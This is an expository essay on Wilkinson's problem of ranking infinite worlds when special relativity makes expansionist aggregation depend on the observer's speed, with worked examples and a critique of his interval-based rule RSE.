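# Wilkinson's relativistic aggregation problem in infinite ethics

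## How to rank infinite worlds by adding value outward from a point

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing infinitely many good or bad events. Many moral theories rank outcomes by adding up the good and the bad in each, but in an infinite universe these sums are either undefined or the same whatever anyone does. The leading response, expansionism, adds value over ever larger regions of space and time and ranks one outcome above another if its running total stays higher. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* (2022), Hayden Wilkinson points out that distance and duration depend on how fast an observer is moving, so two observers can apply the same expansionist rule to the same two outcomes and reach opposite rankings. A solution must rank infinite outcomes in a way that does not depend on an observer's speed.

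In infinite ethics, a world is a complete possible outcome, including everything that happens in all of space and time. An aggregative theory ranks worlds by combining the value of everything in them, wherever and whenever it occurs. Aggregative theories include classical utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the badly off.

### Why plain totals fail

Wilkinson notes that, on the widely accepted flat-lambda model of cosmology, the universe will span an infinite volume of space and time and contain infinitely many instances of every physically possible event, including brains in pleasure and brains in pain. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls a world "canonically infinite" when, for some fixed positive amount, infinitely many things in it are at least that good and infinitely many are at least that bad.

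Suppose that each good event in such a world counts +1 and each bad event −1. If we add them alternately, starting with a good one, the running total switches between 1 and 0. If we add two good events for every bad one, it grows without limit, and if we add two bad events for every good one, it falls without limit. Each order includes every event, because there are infinitely many of both kinds. The result depends on the order of counting, so the total is undefined. Since one undefined sum is no greater than another, Wilkinson concludes that under a theory that relies on plain sums, all the worlds an agent could bring about are incomparable, meaning that neither of two worlds is better and they are not equally good.

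Bostrom calls the result paralysis, since even causing a holocaust and preventing one rank equally. Averaging does not help, because no human act changes the average of an infinite population either. The problem also affects non-utilitarians. Someone who cares about total well-being as well as promises and special duties is left with only the promises and duties to guide them. Ranking worlds is also a narrower question than what to do. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that a deontologist can accept that one murder is a better outcome than five and still forbid committing one to prevent five.

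The problem may not arise on the inflationary view of cosmology, as Wilkinson concedes. On that view, the universe may be infinite while the part of it that anyone can still affect is finite, in which case an agent could change only finitely many things. The flat-lambda model does not avoid the problem in this way.

### The procedure

The method first assigns a value to every spacetime point, meaning every place at every moment. The value of a stubbed toe goes to the point where it happens. The value of a whole life can go to the point of birth or to the midpoint of all the positions the person ever occupies, and the choice doesn't affect what follows. A point where nothing valuable happens gets 0. A(q) is the value at point q in world A, and B(q) is the value there in world B.

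The second step is to match the points of the two worlds, though it is not obvious which points correspond. An agent can affect only events in their causal future, so the worlds they choose between share every event outside it, including the past. Wilkinson uses these shared events to set common coordinates for both worlds. The point one metre in front of the agent and one second from now in A corresponds to the point with the same coordinates in B.

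Third, subtract: D(q) = A(q) − B(q). Everything that the two worlds have in common drops out, however much of it there is.

Fourth, choose a starting point p. Fifth, add up the differences in a ball around p, and let the ball grow. Distance here is the ordinary kind, with time as a fourth dimension:

d(p, q)² = Δt² + Δx² + Δy² + Δz²

This requires a common unit for time and space, so we measure time in seconds and distance in light-seconds, which gives light a speed of 1. S(p, r) is the sum of D(q) over all points q with d(p, q) ≤ r. The sum is finite, because a ball has finite volume and a pleasure needs a brain of some size working for some length of time.

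The rule that Wilkinson calls Spatiotemporal Expansionism, or SE, adapts earlier work by himself and by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan:

A is better than B if, for every starting point p, there is a radius r′ such that S(p, r) > 0 for all r > r′.

The worlds are equally good if, for every p, S(p, r) is exactly 0 from some radius on. The rule covers every p because physics doesn't single out any point in space as the place to start. The lack of a privileged starting point is also a problem for *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which instead uses hyperreal numbers (an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinite ones) to give diverging sums a definite size.

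An example from Vallentyne and Kagan shows the rule at work. Keep one dimension of space and write events as (t, x), time first. In the world Once, there is a happy life, worth 1, at every whole-number place at time 0 and no life at any other time. In the world Recurring, there is such a life at every whole-number place at each of the times 1, 2, 3 and so on. Both plain totals are infinite. Counting outward from the origin (0, 0) gives these totals:

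| Radius | Once | Recurring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 21 | 148 |
| 100 | 201 | 15,608 |

At radius 2 the ball contains five lives from Once, at places −2 to 2, and four from Recurring, at (1, −1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Recurring takes the lead at radius √5, where it gains four more lives and Once gains none. It keeps the lead because its total grows in proportion to r², while the total for Once grows in proportion to r. Starting from a different point only delays this, so Recurring is better. From (−5, 0), for example, Once is ahead by 9 to 8 at radius 7 but behind by 13 to 19 at radius 8.

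SE cannot compare every pair of worlds. Suppose one world has a happy life at place 0 at each of the times 1, 2, 3 and so on, and another has the same lives at place 1. The first world is repeatedly one life ahead and then level when we count from (0, 0), but the second is when we count from (0, 1). Neither condition of SE holds, so SE does not compare them. Wilkinson's stronger version, SE2, also considers how long each lead lasts and settles some cases of this kind. Relativity creates the same problem for SE and SE2.

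SE uses a point's position only to decide when to count its value, and does not treat any place as more important than another. Swapping the values at two points leaves the world exactly as good, because the difference between the original and swapped totals returns to 0 once the ball contains both points.

### Places or persons

The order in which values are added can change the ranking, so the method needs some basis for choosing one. Bostrom gives an example in which an immortal person's days are worth 3, 2, 3, 2, … in one world and 4, 0, 4, 0, … in another. Subtracting the second world's values from the first's gives daily differences of −1, +2, −1, +2, …, and the first world's running total is always higher from the fourth day on. If we instead count three odd-numbered days for every even-numbered one, each group of four adds −3 + 2 = −1, and the second world pulls ahead permanently,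 even though the days are the same. The natural order of time rules out this rearrangement. Vallentyne and Kagan suggested that regions of space and time have such an "essential natural order" and that people arguably do not.

Yet things go well or badly for people, and James Cain's *Infinite Utility* (1995) showed that ranking worlds by how each person fares can conflict with ranking them by adding up value across places or times. In his example, infinitely many immortal people live at fixed places, and a sphere one foot across grows by a foot a year. One action makes everyone inside the sphere suffer and everyone outside it happy; the other does the reverse. The sphere eventually reaches each person, who then suffers for ever under the first action and is happy for ever under the second. Cain thinks the second is clearly better, which seems right. But at any given time the sphere holds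 only finitely many people, with infinitely many outside, so adding up value through time favours the first. Cain was criticising an earlier rule of Vallentyne's that compares totals up to each moment. SE also favours the first action, because the slowly widening sphere fills only a tiny fraction of any large ball in space and time.

Cain's second case has no immortals and never has infinitely many people alive at once, so the problem doesn't depend on either feature. A population starts with one person and triples every month, and everyone lives eighty years and a month. In the first outcome, each person has a month without a headache and then eighty years with one. In the second, each has a month with a headache and then eighty years without one. If a good month counts as +1 and a bad month as −1, every life is worth −959 in the first outcome and +959 in the second. The running total over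 time is still higher in the first, because at any date at least two-thirds of the living are in their first month. Cain suggests that a utilitarian count by persons when one action is better for each individual, and use Vallentyne's method for the remaining cases.

Counting by persons alone also has a worse defect: it compares almost nothing. Suppose infinitely many people have a disease. In world A they get a drug that works for nine in ten, and in world B they get one that works for one in ten. Infinitely many people recover in both worlds, infinitely many only in A, infinitely many only in B, and infinitely many in neither. Take any transitive ranking that ignores who and where people are and satisfies the Pareto principle for persons, under which a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Now imagine two more worlds with the same people. In A*, the people who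 are well are those who recover in B, plus one more. In B*, they are those who recover in A, minus one. By Pareto, A* is better than B, and A is better than B*. But A* and B* divide the population into four infinite groups just as A and B do, so the ranking must treat the two pairs alike. If B were at least as good as A, then B* would be at least as good as A*. A would then be better than B*, hence better than A*, and hence better than B, which is a contradiction. The same argument with the roles of A and B swapped shows that A is not at least as good as B either. The ranking therefore cannot compare A and B, even though the drug in A is nine times as likely to work.

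Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, defends the Pareto principle for persons and concludes that incomparability between infinite worlds is everywhere. Wilkinson goes further. Citing a 2020 paper by Adam Jonsson and Martin Peterson as well as his own work, he claims that an aggregative theory that ignores time will fail to compare any of the outcomes that people ever have to choose between. His unpublished manuscript, *Chaos, add infinitum*, starts from the observation that actions in a chaotic universe often have lasting and unpredictable effects, which would make ordinary choices resemble the choice of drug. The manuscript also weakens the case for places somewhat, because Wilkinson argues in it that chaotic effects defeat the existing proposals for infinite worlds too, and that the solution has peculiar implications of its own.

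Jonsson (2024), in *A statistical view of the infinite utility debate*, argues that three claims cannot all hold in infinite worlds: that an individual's position in space and time is morally irrelevant, that a high probability of a good outcome is better than a low one, and that one act is better than another only if it has some chance of bringing about a better outcome. In the drug example, if position is irrelevant and the outcomes are incomparable, the better drug has no chance of bringing about a better outcome, so under the third claim it cannot be called the better choice.

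Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite utility*, argues that what ultimately matters is "people at times", meaning whoever is born at a given moment, rather than particular persons. He holds that this avoids the unsettling implications of counting by persons and of counting by times, and that it strictly ranks a broad class of worlds that person-centred views leave incomparable. However, because the proposal relies on moments of birth, it still needs an account of when things happen.

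### What special relativity changes

Special relativity, the physics of space and time without gravity, has no single answer to that question. An observer moving at constant velocity assigns times and places to events, and those coordinates make up the observer's reference frame. Take an observer on a planet and a pilot who flies past at v = 0.6, three-fifths of the speed of light, towards increasing x. Both label the moment of passing (0, 0). In her own frame the pilot sits still and the planet recedes at 0.6. No experiment shows that either of them is the one really at rest. An event that the planet's observer places at (t, x) has these coordinates for the pilot:

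t′ = (t − vx) / √(1 − v²), x′ = (x − vt) / √(1 − v²)

At v = 0.6 the square root is 0.8. Changing the frame preserves the matching of points between worlds, because the formula relabels a point and its counterpart in the same way.

Events that are simultaneous in one reference frame may not be simultaneous in another. The events (0, 0) and (0, 4) happen at the same time in the planet's frame, but in the pilot's frame the second is at (−3, 5), three units of time before the first.

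Durations also differ between observers. A clock on the planet strikes at (0, 0) and again at (4, 0). For the pilot, the second strike is at (5, −3), so 5 units pass between the strikes instead of the 4 shown on the clock. This is called time dilation. A duration t on a clock takes t / √(1 − v²) for anyone moving past it at speed v. The planet's observer likewise finds the pilot's clock slow by the same factor.

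Some relations between events hold in every frame. The future light cone of an event consists of all the points that something could reach from it at or below the speed of light. From (0, 0), these are the points where t is at least as large as the distance |x|. The pilot reaches (5, 3), which lies inside the cone, and every observer places it after (0, 0). The point (3, 5) lies outside, since reaching it would take five-thirds of the speed of light. In the pilot's frame it is simultaneous with (0, 0), and in a faster observer's frame it would come earlier. An agent's causal future, the only region where the worlds under comparison differ, is the agent's future light cone.

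Observers also agree on the spacetime interval between two events, the squared distance in space minus the squared separation in time:

s² = Δx² − Δt²

The interval between (0, 0) and (0, 4) is 16 − 0 = 16 on the planet and 25 − 9 = 16 for the pilot. Between the two strikes of the clock, it is −16 in both frames. The interval is Lorentz invariant, which means it is the same in every reference frame of special relativity. When it is negative, the square root of its absolute value is the proper time, the time a clock records when it travels from one event to the other at constant velocity. The pilot's clock therefore reads 4 when she reaches (5, 3), although the planet's observer measures her trip as taking 5.

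The distance d in SE, unlike the interval, depends on the observer's motion. From (0, 0) to the event at (0, 4) in the planet's coordinates, d is 4 for the planet's observer and √34, about 5.8, for the pilot. Their balls therefore contain different events at each radius, so a change of speed can reverse a ranking. This is why the rule that Wilkinson proposes in place of SE measures its regions by the interval.

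## How to check whether a ranking depends on the observer's speed

To test a rule, we take two worlds, write down the coordinates of every event in which they differ, and use the rule to rank the worlds. We then convert the coordinates to those of an observer moving at a different speed and rank the worlds again. If the ranking changes, it depends on the observer's speed. One pair of worlds can be enough to show that a rule fails, but not that it passes.

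Wilkinson imagines a planet called Erid, whose civilisation will last for ever. New Eridians appear at regular intervals and all live equally happy lives. A traveller can either visit Erid or fly past. A visit would make nobody better or worse off, but it would slightly disturb Erid's star and its planets, which would then drift very slowly from where they would otherwise have been. Intuitively, the world with the visit (Moving) and the world without it (Stationary) are equally good.

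### Erid in Newtonian physics

The problem arises even in Newtonian physics. Suppose that the traveller chooses at (0, 0), that an Eridian life worth 1 begins at each time 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that a visit sets Erid moving at 0.1, a tenth of the speed of light (unrealistically fast, but convenient for the arithmetic). In Newtonian physics all observers measure the same times, so life number n falls at (n, 0) in Stationary and at (n, 0.1n) in Moving. Its distance from the origin is n in Stationary and n√1.01, about 1.005n, in Moving. SE therefore counts each life at a slightly larger radius in Moving. Within radius 1,000, it counts 995 lives in Moving and 1,000 in Stationary. Within radius 10,000, it counts 9,950 and 10,000.

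SE requires a permanent lead, and Stationary has one from radius 201 on. Before that, Moving repeatedly draws level just before the next Stationary life enters the ball. As usual, choosing another starting point only delays the result. From (500, 50), a point on Erid's path in Moving, Moving leads by 199 to 173 at radius 100 but trails by 10,450 to 10,499 at radius 10,000. A lower speed also only delays the result, and at a speed of 0.001 the permanent lead begins at a radius of about two million. SE ranks Stationary above Moving at any nonzero speed, although the same people live the same lives in both.

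The Eridians in Moving would reach a different ranking. Newtonian physics also has no privileged state of rest (Galilean relativity), so they can regard themselves as stationary and use the coordinate x′ = x − 0.1t. Their lives are then at (n, 0), and the lives in Stationary are at (n, −0.1n). At radius 1,000, the count is now 1,000 to 995 in favour of Moving.

### Erid at four-fifths of the speed of light

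In special relativity, observers also disagree about time. At a speed of 0.8, the factor √(1 − v²) is 0.6, so time dilation stretches the interval between lives from 1 to 5/3. Erid travels 4/3 in that interval. Life number n in Moving is therefore at (5n/3, 4n/3), while its counterpart in Stationary remains at (n, 0). The Moving life is n√41/3, or about 2.13n, from the origin. At radius 100, the ball contains 46 lives from Moving and 100 from Stationary. The running difference is 46 − 100 = −54, and it falls without limit as the radius grows.

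We now convert to the frame in which Erid is at rest in Moving. The formula with v = 0.8 takes (5n/3, 4n/3) to (n, 0) and (n, 0) to (5n/3, −4n/3). The two sets of lives have swapped distances from the origin, so the difference at radius 100 is 100 − 46 = +54, and Moving is better. The observers also disagree about which world's first life comes earlier, because each places the first life on the planet at rest in their own frame at time 1 and the other at time 5/3.

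For an observer who travels at 0.5 in the same direction, the two possible Erids recede at equal speeds in opposite directions, and the running difference from the origin is 0 at every radius. From (0, 10) in this observer's coordinates, Moving leads by 80 to 73 at radius 100 and never loses its lead, while from (0, −10) Stationary leads by the same margin. Since the lead depends on the starting point, SE cannot compare the worlds for this observer. SE can therefore make Stationary better, Moving better or the two incomparable, depending only on the observer's speed.

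### Which other rules fail

Wilkinson credits Cain and Frank Arntzenius with raising the problem earlier. Cain directed his example at Vallentyne's original rule, which ranks one action above another if its running total is higher from some moment on. In the example, one action brings about two endless series of events, C and D, and the other prevents both. Every C is worth +1, the first D is worth −½ and every later D is worth −1. In one frame, each C happens at the same time as the D with the same number. In another, the first D happens before any C, and each C happens at the same time as the D numbered one higher.

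Cain's description fits the coordinates (3n, 0) for the nth C and (3n, 5) for the nth D. A pilot moving at 0.6 times the speed of light assigns them the times 3.75n and 3.75(n − 1). In the first frame, the total reaches +½ with the first pair and stays there because every later pair cancels out. For the pilot, it drops to −½ with the first D and stays there because each C cancels out the next D, which happens at the same time. The action is therefore right in the first frame and wrong in the pilot's.

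Vallentyne's rule works in the Newtonian Erid, where lives begin at the same times in both worlds and the totals never differ. It fails at 0.8 of the speed of light, because by time 100 there have been 100 lives in Stationary and only 60 in Moving. Wilkinson argues that the rules of Bostrom, of Arntzenius, and of Adam Jonsson and Mark Voorneveld fail in similar cases. Jonsson and Voorneveld give later value less weight, then shrink this discount towards zero. With a discount of 1 per cent per unit of time, the total is 99 for Stationary and about 59 for Moving. With a tenth of that discount, the totals are 999 and about 599, so the gap widens as the discount shrinks.

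| Rule | Moving and Stationary, in Stationary's frame | Moving and Stationary, in Moving's frame |
|---|---|---|
| SE, radius 100 | 46 and 100 | 100 and 46 |
| Vallentyne, up to time 100 | 60 and 100 | 100 and 60 |
| Jonsson and Voorneveld, discount of 1 per cent | 59 and 99 | 99 and 59 |

In *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, Arntzenius (2014) compares the expected value of actions rather than the value of worlds, but his method still adds up value within growing regions. Meacham explains in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that each region in Newtonian spacetime extends the previous one by a fixed distance and time, and that Arntzenius has to choose his regions differently in relativistic spacetime.

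Bostrom's rule uses hyperreal numbers, as does Toby Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite*. Ord suggested the approach to Bostrom in 2004. He represents an infinite total by the sequence of finite totals inside regions of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on, and writes ω for the infinite number given by the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. If the regions are balls in space and time, Stationary is worth ω in its own frame and Moving is worth about 0.47ω. In Moving's frame, the values are swapped, so the ranking still depends on the frame even though hyperreals measure the size of the gap. Ord applies the method to value spread through space, and he acknowledges that special and general relativity raise many further issues. He expects the method to need substantial development before it could work in a physically realistic universe.

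A rule that ignores position avoids the problem. Meacham's own proposal adds up the differences that an action makes to each contribution to value, such as each person's life. It rules out an action only if the sum favors an alternative in every order of counting. In the Erid case every difference is 0, so visiting and flying past are both permissible, whatever the observer's speed. But like counting by persons, the rule often fails to distinguish between actions. In one of Meacham's examples, one action gives infinitely many babies a utility of 9 and infinitely many others 0, and another gives every baby 1. Both actions are permissible, and would still be if the 9 were 1.1.

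### Three quick repairs

Taken literally, SE gives no rankings in special relativity, because its distance d is undefined until we say whose measurements count.

One answer is to rank worlds relative to the agent's speed, so that the better world for a traveller at one speed can be the worse one for a traveller at another. Wilkinson calls this absurd, because an agent could make the worse outcome better by speeding up. He thinks that even people who accept that moral truth varies between cultures should balk at the idea that it varies with speed. In a 2018 conference abstract, *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism*, he suggested that this kind of relativism may be worse than rejecting consequentialism.

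Wilkinson supports this charge mostly by appealing to intuition, and intuitions about time have a poor record. Simultaneity, for example, once seemed absolute. A defender could say that "better" is short for "better in this frame", just as "earlier" sometimes means "earlier in this frame". However, observers who disagree about times still agree on what every clock reads when it passes a given event, so their descriptions can be reconciled as accounts of the same facts. Nothing similar reconciles the two rankings of Erid. A traveller who brakes while deciding between the worlds would have to reverse her decision without learning anything new about either. A second objection does not depend on relativism being absurd. For both the traveller at rest in Stationary and the one at rest in Moving, one of the worlds is better, although nobody fares better in it. Relativising the ranking still gives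 both of them the wrong answer.

Anyone who objects to a ranking because it depends on the observer's speed must also object to pure time discounting, which makes value depend on when it occurs even in a finite world. Real agents also accelerate, and Wilkinson adds that if the regions depended on acceleration too, they would no longer be nested or eventually cover all of spacetime, so the rule would leave out some of the value in the world.

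Another repair, which Cain suggested at the end of his paper, is to apply the rule only when every frame gives the same result. Observers still agree when two worlds differ in finitely many lives, because every observer's ball eventually contains all of those lives. But Stationary and Moving become incomparable, and Wilkinson objects that a rule is seriously inadequate if it cannot compare outcomes as mundane as leaving something where it is and nudging it.

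A small change to the case makes the objection stronger. Suppose that a visit also doubles the value of every Eridian's life, and call the resulting world Improved. Within radius 100 in Stationary's frame, Improved has 46 lives worth 2 each, for a total of 92, while Stationary has a total of 100. Improved's total stays lower because its lives are twice as good but 2.13 times as far out. In the other frame, Improved has the higher total, by 200 to 46. The observers disagree, so the rule cannot rank Improved above Stationary even though everyone is twice as well off in it. The effect is smaller at lower speeds, but even at 0.1 times the speed of light, the rule would fail to rank a world higher for giving every Eridian a 1 per cent benefit.

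Some incomparability is unavoidable. Tarsney and Wilkinson cite a proof that any ranking of infinite worlds that meets two modest conditions must either leave some pairs unranked or have no explicit definition. The conditions are that a world is better if it is better at every location, and that rearranging the values at finitely many locations makes no difference. It is therefore tolerable for a theory to leave a few exotic pairs unranked, but they report that writers on infinite worlds consider a theory refuted if it can't rank the options in any real choice. The one exception they name is Smith, who embraced moral nihilism. Making SE stronger would not enable it to rank the options in the Erid case either. As the 2018 abstract points out, the conflict arises because the theory already gives too many rankings, one for each frame.

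The abstract also discusses treating two worlds as equally good whenever observers disagree about which is better. This gives the right answer for Stationary and Moving, but it makes equality intransitive. Stationary equals both Moving and Improved, yet every observer ranks Improved above Moving, because the same lives happen at the same points and are worth twice as much. An agent who ranked worlds this way would be open to a money pump, a series of acceptable trades that ends in a sure loss. She would swap Improved for Stationary and Stationary for Moving, since she ranks each pair as equal, and then pay to get Improved back.

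### Double light cones

A more promising idea is to define regions by where signals can travel instead of by distance. Arntzenius credits the proposal to Cian Dorr, and Wilkinson examines it in detail. It starts with two points, one of them earlier than the other for all observers. The region contains every point in the earlier one's future light cone from which a signal could still reach the later one. With one dimension of space, the region is a diamond with the two points at its ends. The region is finite, and all observers agree on which events lie inside it. Moving the two points further apart gives a series of growing regions to use in place of SE's balls.

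Suppose the diamond's endpoints are (−99, 0) and (99, 0) in Stationary's frame. A point is inside the diamond if |t| + |x| ≤ 99, which includes the first 99 lives in Stationary. For life number n in Moving, |t| + |x| is 5n/3 + 4n/3 = 3n, so only the first 33 are inside. Moving's count minus Stationary's is 33 − 99 = −66, so Stationary is better. The count is invariant. In Moving's frame, the endpoints are (−165, 132) and (165, −132), and the diamond is long and thin, but it contains the same 33 lives from Moving and the same 99 from Stationary.

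The ranking depends on the observer's speed because of how we chose the endpoints. We put them at the same place, 99 units of time before and after the origin, but observers in relative motion disagree about which points are at the same place. The Eridians in Moving would follow the same instruction by choosing (−99, 0) and (99, 0) in their own coordinates. Their diamond contains 99 lives from Moving and 33 from Stationary, for a difference of +66. As the diamonds grow, the ratio between the two counts approaches √((1 + v)/(1 − v)), which is 3 at a speed of 0.8 and greater than 1 at any speed above zero. Giving Erid even a slight speed is therefore enough to reverse the ranking. Taking the endpoints from the agent's own path would make the result depend on the agent's speed again, while requiring every choice of endpoints to agree would leave the two worlds incomparable.

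## Adding value by spacetime interval: Wilkinson's rule and a test of it

The double light cones failed because observers in relative motion chose different endpoints. Arntzenius discusses another proposal that needs only one point. It keeps SE's procedure but replaces the distance d with the size of the spacetime interval. For a starting point p and a limit R, let T(p, R) be the sum of the differences D(q) over all points q with

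|s²(p, q)| ≤ R²

The bars remove any minus sign. Since the interval is Lorentz invariant, all observers add up the same events in the same order.

The proposal gives the right answer for Erid at 0.8 of the speed of light if we start from (0, 0), where the traveller makes the choice. Life n in Stationary is at (n, 0), so its interval is −n². The same life in Moving is at (5n/3, 4n/3), so its interval is 16n²/9 − 25n²/9 = −n². The two lives enter the region together and cancel, so T is 0 at every R.

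The problem is the shape of the regions. From (0, 0), the event (100, 99) has an interval of −199 and the event (15, 0) has one of −225, so the more distant event enters first. Every point on a light ray through p has an interval of 0, so even the smallest region contains the whole ray. At a late time t, the strip of the region around each ray is about R²/t wide. The strip keeps narrowing, but its total area is infinite because the integral of 1/t diverges.

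Wilkinson shows how the rule can fail by comparing two worlds, Right and Left. In Right, a happy life worth 1 begins at each of the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and so on. In Left, the lives begin at (1, −1), (2, −2), (3, −3) and so on. Nobody can travel along these paths, but a light signal could set off a new life at each place it reaches. Every life in both worlds has an interval of 0 from (0, 0), so the smallest region contains infinitely many +1s and infinitely many −1s, and T is undefined. Wilkinson suspects that almost every practical decision resembles this case, because the available outcomes will differ by an infinite or undefined amount over any infinite volume of the agent's future.

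Wilkinson's earlier abstract, *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism* (2018), takes the region within any given interval to have finite volume. It spreads value over small regions in proportion to their volume, so each running total is finite. It also draws moral conclusions from this, including support for Bentham's claim that value is proportional to duration. The later paper corrects the volume to infinite and credits Arntzenius with the diagnosis. The 2018 solution then fails, because a region of infinite volume can contain infinite value however thinly we spread it.

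### Starting in the agent's past

Wilkinson's new solution still uses the spacetime interval but moves the starting point. The worlds an agent chooses between differ only in the agent's future light cone, so a region can have infinite volume as long as only a finite part of it lies inside that cone. Putting the starting point in the agent's past makes that part finite.

The proof is short with one dimension of space. Put the agent at (0, 0) and the starting point at (−a, 0), with a greater than 0. Let u = t − x and w = t + x. Inside the agent's future light cone, neither u nor w is negative. The size of the interval from the starting point is

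(t + a)² − x² = (u + a)(w + a)

The part of the region inside the cone therefore consists of the points where

(u + a)(w + a) ≤ R², with u ≥ 0 and w ≥ 0

Since w + a is at least a, u + a can be at most R²/a. The same upper limit applies to w + a, so the region is bounded in both directions. When R exceeds a, its area is ½[R² ln(R²/a²) − R² + a²], which is finite but grows without limit as a approaches 0. With three dimensions of space, the same argument works if x stands for the distance from the agent's position.

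Wilkinson argues geometrically. The outer edge of the region approaches the starting point's light cone but never reaches it. The agent's light cone lies inside that cone and parallel to it, so every ray on its surface crosses the outer edge after a finite time. Any starting point strictly inside the agent's past light cone works, because some observer regards it as being at the same place as the agent. A finite region contains only finite value, provided we divide the life of a person who lives for ever into shorter events instead of assigning an infinite value to one point.

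The resulting rule is Relativistic Spatiotemporal Expansionism, or RSE:

A is better than B if there is a starting point p from which T(p, R) is finite and positive for all sufficiently large R, and there is no starting point from which it is finite and negative for all sufficiently large R.

A and B are equally good if there is some starting point from which T is 0 for all R beyond some value, and no starting point from which T becomes permanently positive or permanently negative.

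SE requires every starting point to give the same result, but under RSE one is enough if no other gives the opposite result. RSE can't require the same result from all of them because some give no finite total. From (−1, −1), for example, every life in Right has an interval of 0.

Starting at (−3, 0) shows how the rule should handle the streams. The interval to life number n has size (n + 3)² − n² = 6n + 9 in both worlds, so each pair of lives cancels and T is always 0. Wilkinson concludes that Right and Left are equally good, as are Moving and Stationary.

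### Erid from two other starting points

Both conclusions also require that no other starting point gives either world a permanent lead. Wilkinson asserts this for Erid, where he expects the total from any other point to be 0 beyond some stage, but the arithmetic does not support this.

Take Erid at 0.8 again and start from (−3, 0), three units of time before the choice. The intervals to life number n have these sizes:

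Stationary: (n + 3)²

Moving: (5n/3 + 3)² − (4n/3)² = n² + 10n + 9 = (n + 5)² − 16

A clock that travels from the starting point to the nth life reads n + 3 in Stationary. In Moving it reads slightly less than n + 5, by an amount that shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Each life in Moving therefore enters the region almost two units after its counterpart. At R = 100, the region contains 95 lives from Moving and 97 from Stationary, so the difference is −2. Just before R reaches 100, the 95th life in Moving has entered but the 97th in Stationary has not, so the difference is −1. From R = 7 on, the difference is always −1 or −2, so this starting point favours Stationary.

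The point (−5, −4) is also in the agent's past and lies on Erid's path in Moving, extended backwards. Starting there swaps the formulas, so the size of the interval is (n + 3)² for Moving and (n + 5)² − 16 for Stationary. The difference settles at +2 or +1, which favours Moving. Neither world can then be better under RSE, because each does worse from some starting point. They cannot be equally good either, even though T is always 0 from (0, 0).

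Moving the starting point further back increases Stationary's lead. From (−30, 0), the difference settles at −20 or −19. A low speed only requires an earlier start. At a tenth of the speed of light, starting 200 units before the choice gives Stationary a permanent lead, and special relativity puts no limit on how early the starting point can be.

The problem does not come from a misprint. Wilkinson's accepted manuscript has the same wording as the published article, and his explanation of the rule also treats a starting point as opposed if its total stays positive or negative beyond some distance. Oxford's repository record for the article lists no correction, and no published reply appears to have raised the problem.

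### The streams from off-centre

The streams fare worse, because the lead grows without limit. From (−3, 1), the intervals to life number n have these sizes:

Right: (n + 3)² − (n − 1)² = 8n + 8

Left: (n + 3)² − (n + 1)² = 4n + 8

When the limit R² is 808, the region contains 100 lives from Right and 200 from Left. The counts are reversed when the starting point is (−3, −1). Both starting points are strictly inside the agent's past light cone and give finite totals, so RSE leaves Right and Left incomparable as well.

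| Worlds | Starting point | Limit R² | Lives counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and Stationary | (0, 0) | 10,000 | 100 and 100 | 0 |
| Moving and Stationary | (−3, 0) | 10,000 | 95 and 97 | −2 |
| Moving and Stationary | (−5, −4) | 10,000 | 97 and 95 | +2 |
| Right and Left | (−3, 0) | 808 | 133 and 133 | 0 |
| Right and Left | (−3, 1) | 808 | 100 and 200 | −100 |
| Right and Left | (−3, −1) | 808 | 200 and 100 | +100 |

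The starting points disagree for the same reason that observers did under SE. The slope of a straight line from a past starting point to the agent gives a velocity. The line from (−3, 1) to (0, 0) is the path of an observer who moves left at a third of the speed of light. In that observer's frame, the lives in Right come at multiples of √2 and those in Left at multiples of 1/√2, so the lives in Left are packed twice as closely, the same two-to-one ratio that RSE gives from (−3, 1). All observers agree about what each starting point favours, but the result now depends on the choice of starting point, as it depended on the observer's speed under SE.

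### Why SE2 does not help

Wilkinson considers off-centre starting points for the streams. He says in a footnote that the total would differ from 0 only for shorter and shorter stretches, and that SE2 handles such cases. He also relies on SE2 to repair RSE, which as stated can give intransitive rankings.

Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be the distances from p, in increasing order, at which the two worlds differ. SE2 multiplies the running difference at each of these distances by the gap to the next one and adds up the products, so a difference counts for more the longer it lasts. A is better than B if this sum goes to +∞ from every starting point. The worlds are equally good if it stays within fixed bounds.

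Suppose one world has a happy life at each time 1, 2, 3 and so on, and another has the same lives half a unit later. Counting from (0, 0), the first world is one life ahead half the time and level the other half. SE cannot compare them. But each lead adds ½ to the SE2 total, which goes to +∞, so the first world is better by SE2.

When intervals replace distances, the new total for Erid goes to −∞ from (−3, 0) and to +∞ from (−5, −4). From (−3, 0), the running difference is eventually always −1 or −2. The total for the streams diverges even faster. SE2 can discount leads that keep disappearing, but not permanent leads like these.

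SE2 creates more disagreement than RSE at low speeds. When Erid moves at a tenth of the speed of light, a start at (−3, 0) puts Stationary one life ahead for only about 1.5 per cent of each unit of R. This lead doesn't count under RSE, because the difference keeps returning to 0. SE2 adds up all the brief leads, and their sum is infinite.

Leads that really get shorter can cause problems too. In the earlier example of endless lives at place 0 or place 1, the nth lead lasts about 1/(2n), and these lengths also add up to infinity.

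### What RSE can still rank

RSE fails here by giving no verdict. It gives every observer the same result, because observers agree on every interval and consider the same set of starting points. RSE also handles finite changes correctly. If two worlds differ only in one added good life, T is 1 from every starting point once the region contains that life, so the world with the extra life is better. An average over an infinite population, the kind of measure that Marcus Pivato defends in *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, would not reflect Erid's lead of one or two lives, but it would not reflect the added life either.

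RSE also ranks Improved, the world in which Erid moves and every life is worth 2, above Stationary. At R = 100, Improved leads by 190 to 97 from (−3, 0) and by 194 to 95 from (−5, −4). From any starting point, the number of lives counted on either Erid grows by about one per unit of R, so the difference between the two counts stays bounded. Doubling the value of the moving lives must therefore eventually outweigh that difference, and so must raising it by only 1 per cent. With the 1 per cent increase, the moving lives counted from (−3, 0) are worth 1,004.95 at R = 1,000, against 997 for the stationary ones. RSE is therefore a real advance on applying SE only when every frame agrees.

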